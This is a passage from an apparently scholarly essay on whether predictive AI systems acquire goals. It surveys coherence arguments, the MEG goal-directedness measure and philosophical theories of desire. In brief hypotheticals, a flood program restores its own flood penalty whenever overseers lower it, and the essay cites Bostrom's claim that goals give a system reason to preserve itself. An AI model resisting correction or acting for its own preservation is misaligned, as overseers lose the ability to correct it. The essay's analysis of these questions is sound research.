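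Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, links the four axioms to expected utility but does not involve losses. Savage's theorem is similar, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

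Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. Suppose the flood program gives a 90% chance that the town stays dry and a 20% chance that it floods, and will buy bets at those odds. A bookmaker sells it one ticket for $90 that pays $100 if the town stays dry, and another for $20 that pays $100 if it floods. The program spends $110 and is certain to get back $100. To avoid this loss, the program needs probabilities that add up to 100%. It doesn't need to prefer either outcome, so a predictor can have coherent forecasts and still be indifferent to what it predicts.

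Money pumps would have to show that violating the rest of the axioms can lead to losses. Thornley notes that Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each axiom. But these arguments are not theorems, and they rest on assumptions that a particular AI might not satisfy. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

An agent violates completeness if it has a *preferential gap*. Thornley gives the example of a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of cash would make her prefer that pot.

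The gap in her preferences seems to expose her to a loss. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she is giving up. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, which she considers worse than the egg and the dollar she started with.

She can prevent this by never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid these losses, even though it can't be described as maximising expected utility.

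Some commenters on Thornley's essay thought its title was unfair, because the theorems are real and do concern coherence. Thornley was happy to let them call the results "coherence theorems", but pointed out that the argument about AI would still start from a false premise.

Another reader argued that the policy makes an agent look as though its preferences were complete. Once the woman has refused the egg, her memory of what she gave up affects her later choices, and after enough trades an observer might see no gaps in her preferences. Thornley called these great points and had not yet settled on an answer. A third commenter thought the policy could be demanding, since an agent must remember what it has turned down, and doubted that it would help against an opponent that doesn't offer a choice.

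These replies make it less likely that agents with preferential gaps will be common or easy to recognise. They don't restore the claim that such agents must suffer sure losses, which the argument about AI depends on.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks Shah's objection proves less than people suppose, because it concerns what is logically possible, whereas people worried about AI want to know what is likely. Even if coherence permits every behaviour, a push towards coherence could make some behaviours much more common than others.

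She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening-only access, $1 more than the original membership. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this the best possible result. But if the program has separate preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards.

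Conflict inside a system can make its behaviour change, even if it has looked fine so far. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once the argument ends.

Pressure to remove such conflicts could come from the system itself, which might detect the waste and adjust its preferences, from its makers, who might fix the system, or from more consistent systems, which might outcompete it. For example, a water authority that found $3,000 missing would probably merge the three departments' cost rules into one.

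Grace expects these repairs to make systems more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Suppose a creature will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to come to want one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less and so pursues red and blue balls more effectively. The repairs are very unlikely to produce a creature that wants only to twitch in a certain pattern.

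Grace cautions that the pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make choices that violate the axioms. According to her 2021 summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a system would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, treated the loss as a reason to change and could alter its own preferences.

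Shah replied that he and Grace mostly agreed. He had been arguing against the inference that a system cares about something because it is intelligent. He accepted that coherence could strengthen the goals of a system that already cares about outcomes, even weakly, though he didn't know by how much. He doubted that "caring about things" accurately describes GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Grace suggested that the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals.

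A flood program that only returns probabilities has no conflicting preferences to repair, so the pressure Grace describes does not lead it to prefer a dry town. At most, that pressure could make its forecasts consistent. Someone who thinks prediction leads to goals still has to explain how the program comes to rank outcomes.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the more basic objection that Grace's answer depends on preferences inside a system, separate from its behaviour, and that nobody has a good account of these preferences. In a footnote, she tries to define them by the system's tendency to favour certain outcomes, which is itself behaviour. Ngo compared utility to health points in a computer game. Players can prove things about health points, such as that having more is always good, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But trying to maximise health points would teach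 a doctor designing an artificial liver little about how livers work.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theory of health points would be very useful if doctors could use it to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use but worried that researchers would try to design or understand minds with a concept that works only as a rough description. Ngo's criticism doesn't show that the pressure is absent. Anyone can find the conflicting preferences in the three cost rules by reading the program, but a trained network has no table of costs to read. For such systems, Grace's argument relies on a distinction that researchers can't yet draw.

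### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Nobody could have written down the utility function for the twitching robot before it twitched, so the function can't be used to predict the next twitch. A goal that explains behaviour should also help predict it. For example, someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code.

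In a reply to Shah, Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as pursuing a goal. A robot that only twitches fails this test, because a short program that prints "twitch" again and again predicts it as well as a longer program that models the world and looks up the robot's supposed goal.

Shah thought the test depended too much on the observer. Many people can best predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, but that gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that a mouse is goal-directed too and isn't dangerous. He thought the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes.

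The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure. It also describes an earlier method by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which calculates the probability that an observed system is an "agent" pursuing a goal and not "just a device". That method gives simple goals a higher starting probability than complicated ones.

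A penalty for complexity deals with the twitching robot. Suppose the robot twitches left or right at random 60 times. The hypothesis that its goal is to produce exactly that sequence predicts every twitch, but the sequence takes about 60 binary digits to specify, so the hypothesis has a starting probability of around 1 in 2^60. Random twitching also has a 1 in 2^60 chance of producing the sequence. The goal hypothesis's perfect predictions only make up for its low starting probability, so the observer has no reason to prefer it.

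MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees it and moves left or right. To test whether the mouse wants the cheese, they assign a utility of +1 to getting cheese and −1 to getting none, then work out how a mouse with that goal would behave.

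A real mouse makes mistakes, so the model has to allow for different levels of skill. For each level, the researchers choose the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, in order to assume as little as possible. For a single decision, this gives the formula

q(action) = exp(β × EU(action)) / Σ exp(β × EU(any action))

Here q is the probability the model predicts for an action, and EU is the action's expected utility. The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. When β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it chooses the better action more often.

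The score is the advantage of this model over random guessing. If the mouse has n options,

MEG = max over β of E[ ln q(action taken) − ln(1/n) ]

E is an average over what the mouse actually does. For a task with several decisions, the researchers add up the terms for each one and let the model plan ahead.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best value of β is about 1.10, at which the model also predicts 90%. Its average logarithmic score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325. Random guessing scores −ln 2, or −0.693. The difference is ln 2 − 0.325, about 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Other mice would score as follows:

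| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.37 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score as one that approaches it 90% of the time, because the cheese predicts both mice's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score instead.

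They proved that changing the scale of the utilities doesn't affect the score, so a cheese worth 100 points gives the same result as one worth 1. They also proved that a system scores zero for outcomes it can't influence. The flood program therefore scores zero for keeping the town dry if nobody acts on its forecasts, however accurate they are.

When researchers don't know what a system might want, they can search through many utility functions and take the highest goal-directedness score. This brings back the danger that some absurd goal will fit perfectly. To avoid it, the researchers choose which facts the utility may depend on and leave out the system's own actions. A robot with a fixed pattern of twitches gets the maximum score if its utility can depend on the twitches, but scores zero if its utility can depend only on where the furniture is and the twitches never move the furniture.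 For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would teach us little.

The researchers tested the measure on a simulated walker in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the walker towards the cliff. As they mixed more random moves into its behaviour, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four along each edge. A perfect walker now scored lower when measured against the goal of reaching that area, because more ways of walking led there and arriving was weaker evidence that it was trying to. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted its behaviour, the score stayed high. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching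 only those squares predicted its path better than the goal of reaching the whole area.

### What a high score leaves open

The measure can detect a system's goal of doing its assigned task, but only if the researchers include the instruction in the utility function. For example, a program might control a dam where opening the gate keeps the town dry and closing it fills the reservoir. Each morning the engineer asks for one or the other, equally often, and the program always does as asked. It opens the gate on half the days, so it scores zero for the goal of keeping the town dry. It scores 0.69, the maximum, if the utility function can depend on the engineer's request. A program with a standing goal of keeping the town dry would open the gate every day, scoring 0.69 for that goal and zero for obedience.

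These two programs are easy to tell apart because the instructions vary. If the engineer asked for a dry town every morning, both programs would open the gate every day and get identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations where researchers observe it. In its training levels, the CoinRun network would have scored equally well for the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level.

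The measure also can't distinguish a system's end goals from goals that are only means to them. If the gate affects the town only through the river, a program that appears to aim for a dry town must appear to aim for certain river levels at least as strongly. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Researchers can therefore look for signs of a distant goal in the early steps toward it, without waiting years for the outcome.

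A high score doesn't show how a system came to favour an outcome either. Suppose a newspaper's program always publishes a 98% chance of a bank run when 10% would have been just as accurate. If those are its only two options, it scores 0.69 for causing runs. It would get this score whether it picked the more predictable future on purpose or only revised a first guess until the guess matched readers' reactions.

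Researchers can't calculate the score from a recording alone, because they have to be able to run different behaviours in the system's environment. The calculation may also be impossible for large problems, and the published tests used only small grids.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument relies largely on variations of an example about a mouse and cheese.

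In one variation, the corridor contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so Rajcic and Søgaard say that wandering about looks the same as pursuing the goal. In another variation, a stone, which can't move, replaces the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues can answer both, because their measure gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may deal with the stone, but they object that zero is also the highest possible score in a corridor without cheese, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a low score means a lack of evidence, and testing whether the mouse wants cheese requires a corridor with cheese in it.

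A third mouse lives next to a black hole and falls in whichever way it goes. Again, both actions have the same expected utility, so the model predicts each with 50% probability and the mouse scores zero for wanting the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer depends on how one describes the situation. They have a point, because if the researchers also recorded how long the fall took, a mouse that always took the quicker route would score 0.69 for wanting to arrive early. This is a reason to state which facts the researchers recorded, but the calculation is still correct for those facts.

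The problem of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. Experimenters can separate some of these goals by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse beforehand, much as Tolman and Gleitman did when they shocked rats in a box where the animals had found food. But each test rules out only some descriptions, and since one can always add another detail to a goal, no finite set of tests will reduce the possibilities to one. A defender can reply that this is true of every scientific hypothesis, and that researchers need only rule out the differences that matter to them. With an AI system, though, researchers may not have thought to test for the difference that matters.

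Rajcic and Søgaard then put a second mouse in the grid. Each mouse's best move now depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects from it. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially. One could hold the second mouse's habits fixed and treat it as part of the environment, but this works only until the mice start adapting to each other. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI systems that deal with people and other AIs. But a quantity can be too hard to compute and still have a definite value, so the problem doesn't show that the answer is subjective.

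Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system avoids these problems, because systems could pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't store their goals directly.

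The experiment is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Sorting points into two groups hardly counts as a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might come from the kind of program they used to read the weights. Bush and colleagues had more success reading the Sokoban network's activity while it played. They found plans rather than goals, but their success gives some reason to think that researchers can learn more from a network's activity than from its stored weights.

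Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They say they are open to treating such measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues already accept much of this, since they say their score depends heavily on the choice of variables.

A measurement can depend on a choice without being subjective. A car's speed depends on what one measures it against, but two people who both measure it against the road will agree. Likewise, two researchers who choose the same environment, the same facts and the same set of possible goals will calculate the same MEG. If they choose different goals, however, nobody has a rule for converting a score for "cheese" into a score for "food", as physicists have for converting a speed measured against the road into one measured against a train.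 Nor does anybody have a rule for deciding which of the two describes the mouse's actual goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put systems into realistic simulations and watch what they do. Observers could record how persistently the flood program tries other gates when one jams, without first deciding what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that this works only as far as the simulation resembles the world, and that the ways people use AI keep changing. The authority would also want to predict what the program will do in a season that nobody simulated, and for that it would need some account of the program's goal.

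## When a goal is the system's own

Suppose the water authority watches the flood program for years and finds that it keeps the town dry no matter what the engineer asks for. The program then has a standing goal, but the authority could still wonder whether the goal is the program's own. The question seems easier with people, because a mother's wish that her children do well is plainly hers. But philosophers give different explanations of why it is hers, and those explanations lead to different answers about machines. They also disagree about whether knowledge alone could have given her the wish.

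### Can a belief move anyone?

In the eighteenth century, Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reasoning to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts only for purposes such as paying a debt or going to market. If he were indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one leads to the other wouldn't move him. In a later restatement, Hume wrote that facts that are neither good nor bad for us can't motivate us, whether we know them or not.

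Hume accepted that reasoning can change what people want. A man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste wonderful stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it doesn't. He still likes good food, and only his opinion of this fruit has changed. Hume thought reason can condemn a desire only if it rests on a mistake or leads to useless action. He wrote that even someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched isn't going against reason. He argued that people think otherwise because they mistake calm desires, such as kindness to children, for reasoning.

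Philosophers who hold views of this kind call themselves Humeans, although *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* (2009) concludes that Hume's own position doesn't fit into the modern debate. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, states the theory as two claims:

- Action requires a desire, and the only other mental state it requires is a belief about how to satisfy that desire.
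- Reasoning can change a desire only if the reasoning started from a desire.

If the second claim is true, a program that starts with only forecasts can't reason its way to wanting the town dry. The claim covers only reasoning, so a training process that rewarded dry towns could still produce that preference, much as evolution produced hunger.

### The shopper and the detective

Humeans need to say how a desire differs from a belief. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Elizabeth Anscombe's story about a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. This is so even though the list and the record could contain the same words. A desire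 is like the list because the world is supposed to match it, and a belief is like the record because it is supposed to match the world. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*.

Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what beliefs and desires do. When someone perceives that something is not the case, a belief that it is the case tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. The flood program with its cost table fits this description well. When the gauge shows water in the high street, the program discards its estimate that the street is dry, but the cost of a flood stays in the table, and the planner searches for a gate setting that will drain the street.

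Smith used the distinction to argue for the Humean view. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that persists while the world doesn't match it and that disposes one to make the world match. Such a state is a desire, so acting for a reason requires a desire.

Sobel and Copp give two counterexamples to Smith's description of beliefs and desires. Fred is sure it won't rain and stays sure as enormous black clouds approach, so his belief outlasts contrary evidence, as a desire is supposed to. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, but her desire for them to win fades whenever they start losing, which is how a belief should respond to evidence. Smith's defenders can answer that Fred does nothing to hold off the rain, so his state doesn't fit Smith's description of a desire either. But that leaves his state unclassified, which is awkward for a description meant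 to distinguish beliefs from desires.

They also object to Smith's use of perception. An experienced driver who sees a shimmering puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she knows the puddle is a mirage. A perception removes a belief only if the person trusts the perception, and trusting it means believing what it shows. Smith would then be using belief to explain belief. This is a problem for a definition, but engineers can point to the flood program's cost table without defining desire.

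### Seeing a reason

The opposing view is that seeing a reason to do something can itself move a person. Thomas Nagel defended this view with cases of prudence. For example, a woman of thirty might judge that she has reason to save for her old age and start saving, although she had felt no urge to. Nagel would allow that she wants to save, but he thought the judgement produced the want. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, a critical discussion of his work, he claimed that judging oneself to have a reason always has some power to motivate.

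A Humean will answer that she must already have wanted her later life to go well. Whether this is a good answer depends on the evidence for that desire. According to lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then it is trivially true that every action has a desire behind it. If the Humean's only evidence for the desire is her saving, the claim is trivial in this way, and Nagel can accept it.

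John McDowell uses moral examples, such as a kind person who notices that a friend is upset and goes over to her, while someone else who could state the same facts stays where he is. On McDowell's view, the second person doesn't see the situation as the kind person does, and the kind person's way of seeing it explains the action without any separate desire. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst, 2022) defends McDowell's claim that moral reasons don't depend on what a person desires. Smith (1989) names McDowell and Mark Platts as philosophers who think that states of knowing or believing may be enough to constitute a motivating reason.

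The two people in the room might make identical predictions about the friend, including what would comfort her and how long she would cry if left alone. If so, whatever the kind person sees that the other doesn't has no effect on her predictions, and training a program for accuracy wouldn't reward it for seeing the same thing.

Some philosophers take a position between these two. The overview in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes rationalists who accept that every intentional action needs a desire but think a belief can produce one. On their view, someone who comes to believe she is obliged to give $200 to Oxfam may start wanting to give it solely because of that belief. Others think some mental states, which they call "besires", are both beliefs and desires.

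### Lewis's objection

In *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999; first printed in 1988), David Lewis took the Humean side and tried to settle part of the dispute by calculation. He began with an opponent's example. A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, a fair-minded old friend of yours, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, so your belief seems to have overridden your desire. Lewis replied that desires can be warm or cold. You have a warm desire to work with Neiss, because you would enjoy it, but you also have a cold desire to hire the best candidate, much like Hume's calm passions.

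He then considered a precise version of the opposing view. It holds that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it would be good:

V(A) = C(A is good)

V is how much she values A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is the probability she gives. Suppose the engineer is at home and doesn't know whether the keeper has opened the gate. She gives it a 50% chance, and a 60% chance that opening it tonight would be good. She then reads a report suggesting that the keeper is too timid, and tends to leave the gate closed on nights when it ought to be open. Her probabilities change as follows:

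| Possibility | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Open, and opening is good | 30% | 30% |
| Open, and opening isn't good | 20% | 20% |
| Closed, and opening is good | 30% | 40% |
| Closed, and opening isn't good | 20% | 10% |
| Total chance that opening is good | 60% | 70% |

According to the formula, she should now value an open gate at 0.7. Then the keeper phones to say he has opened it. This leaves only the top two rows, where the chance that opening is good is 30 out of 50, or 60%, so the formula now requires a value of 0.6. But in the decision theory Lewis was using, the value of an open gate is an average over the ways the gate could be open, and hearing that it is open doesn't change that average. Her value would therefore have to both stay at 0.7 and fall to 0.6.

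Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept the calculation but point out that it holds the meaning of "good" fixed while her beliefs change. If what is good for her depends partly on her state of mind, as several theories of ethics imply, the statement she assigns a probability to may change along with the probability, and the contradiction need not arise. Lewis foresaw this reply but thought it too easy, since with enough freedom one can always find a statement whose probability matches the value.

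Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed another way to avoid the problem by tying desire to expected goodness. Suppose an open gate is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 2. The engineer should then value it at 6. The keeper's call doesn't change this value, because the engineer calculated it by supposing that the gate was open. Broome thought that both Humeans and their opponents should accept this. The later paper *Desire Expectation Invariance* agrees that desires tied to expected goodness can be consistent with decision theory, provided that the statements about value don't have fixed contents.

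Lewis therefore refuted one exact formula but not the broader view. Broome's calculation has the same form as the dam planner's, with goodness in place of the engineer's points. The arithmetic works whether the numbers represent what somebody wants or what they believe to be good.

### What this means for a predictor

If the Humeans are right, the inference from prediction to goals fails at its second step, from foreseeing outcomes to ranking them. On their opponents' view, that step may sometimes succeed, but ordinary forecasts still aren't enough. The online essay *Moral Motivation*, which argues against the Humeans, gives the example of someone at a station who believes that the airport train is about to leave. That belief isn't about whether getting to the airport would be good, so it gives her no reason to board. She would need a belief about what is good or what she ought to do, and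 the flood program has no such beliefs.

A language model's training text is full of claims about right and wrong, but the model can learn to predict them without making those judgments itself. Predicting that people will call a flood terrible is a forecast about people. A historian can likewise predict what a medieval bishop would have called a sin without sharing the bishop's view. For Nagel's argument to apply, the model would have to judge that it had a reason to act, and training it to predict text rewards it only for knowing what others would write.

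Suppose a predictor did reach such a judgement and the judgement motivated it to act. If the judgement was correct, anyone who saw the same reason would have cause to share the resulting goal. So this route from knowledge to goals gives little support to the fear that a superintelligent forecaster would come to want something absurd, such as a world full of paperclips. The predictor could acquire a bad goal this way only if it was wrong about what it had reason to do, but Hume's opponents can't guarantee that it would be right.

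### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's Weather Watchers are imaginary creatures that can't move and aren't disposed to try. They see clouds gather, remember past storms, expect rain and hope for sun. Strawson used them to argue that a mind needs no connection with behaviour.

The Weather Watchers hope for sun as well as predicting the weather, so they rank outcomes, even though they don't act on the ranking. If such creatures are possible, they are a problem for Smith's account of desire, which explains a desire as a disposition to bring something about. The flood program is more like an imagined second species on the same planet that expects rain or sun and doesn't mind which comes.

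A critic could doubt that either species is conceivable. We can tell whether an ordinary person hopes for sun or for rain by what she would do about it. The Weather Watchers would do nothing in either case, so something else must make their hope a hope for sun. Strawson's defenders can point to feelings, since a Weather Watcher is pleased when the sun comes out and disappointed when it doesn't. The critic can then ask what makes a feeling pleasure in a creature that would do nothing to prolong it. The brain-injured patients who know what they want but can't get started don't settle the matter, because they still act when somebody prompts them.

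Thinking might also involve action. When a Weather Watcher turns from the clouds to wonder about tomorrow's wind, something must have shifted her attention. That may require a preference about what to think about, which an indifferent species would also need. The flood program has such a preference when it selects which simulation to run, and this preference concerns nothing outside the program.

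Even if both species are conceivable, that is little evidence of what training is likely to produce. The example is useful against the claim that prediction without wanting is a contradiction, but much less so against the claim that it is rare.

### A goal that predicts behaviour

Dennett sets the least demanding test for whether a goal is a system's own. We take what he called the *intentional stance* when we predict a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. A chess engine qualifies because we can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win, and on Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether it really wants to.

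The best argument for this view is that we have always attributed goals to one another this way. We say that a mother wants her children to do well without examining her neurons. People who demand more evidence before saying that a machine wants something need to explain what further evidence they have about their friends.

The criterion seems to make the goal depend on the observer. List avoids this by treating successful prediction as evidence of a goal, not as what having a goal consists in. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity would exist even if nobody had used it to explain anything. List's version requires a real state inside the system. The action must depend on that state, and must also happen in similar circumstances when the state is present. The flood program's cost table meets this standard, since deleting the penalty for floods would lead the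 planner to close the gate.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue more generally that behaviour can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems may behave alike while working differently inside. The abstract *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes to address this by intervening on a system to test whether a mechanism inside it stores the apparent goal and keeps it stable.

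None of these repairs shows whose goal it is. The engineer typed in the cost table, but if the program had come up with it alone, the table would cause the same gate movements and we could predict them from it equally well. Dennett would probably say that no further test is needed, but anyone who thinks the origin of a goal matters needs one.

### A goal that learning shaped

In the 1980s, Fred Dretske based his theory on where a system's behaviour comes from. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as a room cools and switches on the heating. The strip controls the heating because an engineer who knew what the bending meant connected them. A rat, by contrast, can learn to press a lever when a light is on because pressing it then brings food. A state in the rat's brain that registers the light has gained control of its paw because of what happened when the rat pressed. The rat's own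 past explains this connection, and the rat desires the outcome that reinforced it.

Dretske's theory explains why a thermostat's goal seems to belong to the householder and a rat's goal to the rat. It also distinguishes between two flood programs that open the same gates, one with a cost table that the engineer typed in and one that learned from thousands of simulated floods.

Patrick Butlin noticed that the theory counts too many systems as having goals of their own. A weather model would qualify, because it learns to respond to its inputs by being corrected whenever it is wrong. Butlin adds the condition that a system must learn from the effects of its outputs. A system trained by reinforcement does this when it learns to choose outputs that lead to better situations later, as a chess player gives up a pawn to win a rook five moves on. A system trained by correction learns to improve each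 answer separately, regardless of what the answer leads to. Butlin concludes that reinforcement can produce agents and that this kind of correction doesn't. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they train a predictor without rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions.

Somebody still has to choose the reward. If the authority chose to reward the program for dry streets, one could say that the goal is the authority's after all. Dretske's supporters can reply that the rat didn't choose to find food rewarding either, and that we still call its hunger its own even though it evolved.

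Copies pose another problem for Dretske's test. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy talks and acts as the man would, but it has learned nothing, so by the test it has no desires, even when it walks to the fridge. An engineer can copy a trained network in seconds, and defenders of the test can say that the copy inherits the original's history. But if she had typed in the same numbers by luck, the network would have no history, and it would still handle the dam in exactly the same way.

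Kagan and colleagues also tie agency to change, but they ask whether a system is still changing. They sort systems into three classes: those that only react, those that have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and those that alter their own rules as a result of their past activity. Only systems in the last class can be agents, though being in that class does not guarantee agency. A network that learned by reinforcement and then had its weights frozen would pass Butlin's test, but might fail this one unless its activity changed how it processed later inputs.

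### A goal that organises plans

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the Friday train to her sister's wedding. She buys a ticket, turns down a dinner on Friday and starts wondering how to get to the station. She doesn't reconsider the decision every morning. Michael Bratman argued that an intention like hers rules out other options and gives her things to arrange in a way that a desire can't. She may also want to go to the dinner, but she can want that without giving up the train or planning the evening. PhilPapers lists this view as a second departure from the simple Humean picture, because it treats intentions as a separate kind of state and not a combination of beliefs and desires.

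Bratman mainly argues that people have little time to think, so somebody who reconsidered every option at every moment would never get anything done. A dam with ten gates has too many possible plans for a single day to compare them all, so a good planner might also settle on releasing water on Tuesday and fit the other days around that. By this test, a goal belongs to a system if the system keeps it, looks for ways to achieve it and rules out options that conflict with it.

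The test identifies much of what worries people about standing goals, because a system that holds to its intentions is harder to divert. It works less well as a test of whether the goals are the system's own. A removal firm can make a detailed plan to get a piano upstairs and stick to it, but the customer still decides where the piano goes. Programmers have also built software on Bratman's theory, with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and few people think this makes a warehouse robot's deliveries its own goals. In later work, Bratman put more weight on a person's policies about which of her desires should count when she decides what to do. He thought these policies represent her own standpoint because they hold her life together over time.

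### A goal that the agent endorses

Harry Frankfurt compared people addicted to a drug. One hates the craving and fights it. When he gives in, he feels that something has overpowered him, although the craving is in his own head. Another is glad to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt explained the difference by their desires about their desires. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his wish to stay clean, so that wish is his own in a way that the craving isn't. Frankfurt used the word *wanton* for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it.

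This is the only theory here that starts from the experience of a motive that feels alien. It also explains why the engineer's cost table doesn't seem to be the program's own, since the program has no attitude toward the table.

An engineer could easily give the program a preference about its preferences by adding a second table that ranks cost tables and having the program restore the flood penalty whenever somebody lowers it. The program might then be dangerous to the town, but it is hard to believe that the second table would make the first one the program's own. Gary Watson raised the same problem about people. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, and something has to explain why it should have more authority than the addict's craving. If the explanation is that the addict endorses it too, he needs a third desire to endorse the second, a fourth to endorse the third, and so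 on. Frankfurt later said that the series ends when a person commits himself wholeheartedly, but one can also ask who instilled that wholeheartedness.

The theory also implies that a toddler's desire for a biscuit is not her own, because she has no view about that desire. Frankfurt counted small children as wantons, but the desire still seems to be hers.

### A goal that comes from staying alive

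Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a system's goals begin with its need to keep itself going. They define an agent as a system that maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings, acts on those surroundings as well as being acted on, and does so according to a norm that comes from this need. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an example. It will die if it swims the wrong way for long enough, so things can go well or badly for it without anybody having decided what counts as going well.

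This theory gives a clearer reason than any other why an outcome should matter to the system itself. A flooded town makes no difference to the flood program, which would run just as well on a computer in another country. A robot that drives to its charging point whenever its battery is low comes a little closer to having a goal of its own, but engineers gave it that rule, and it doesn't rebuild its own parts as a living cell does.

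Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a system has goals because it has to keep itself running. Some supporters of active inference hold a similar view. This differs from Bostrom's claim that many goals give a system a reason to preserve itself, in which the goals come first.

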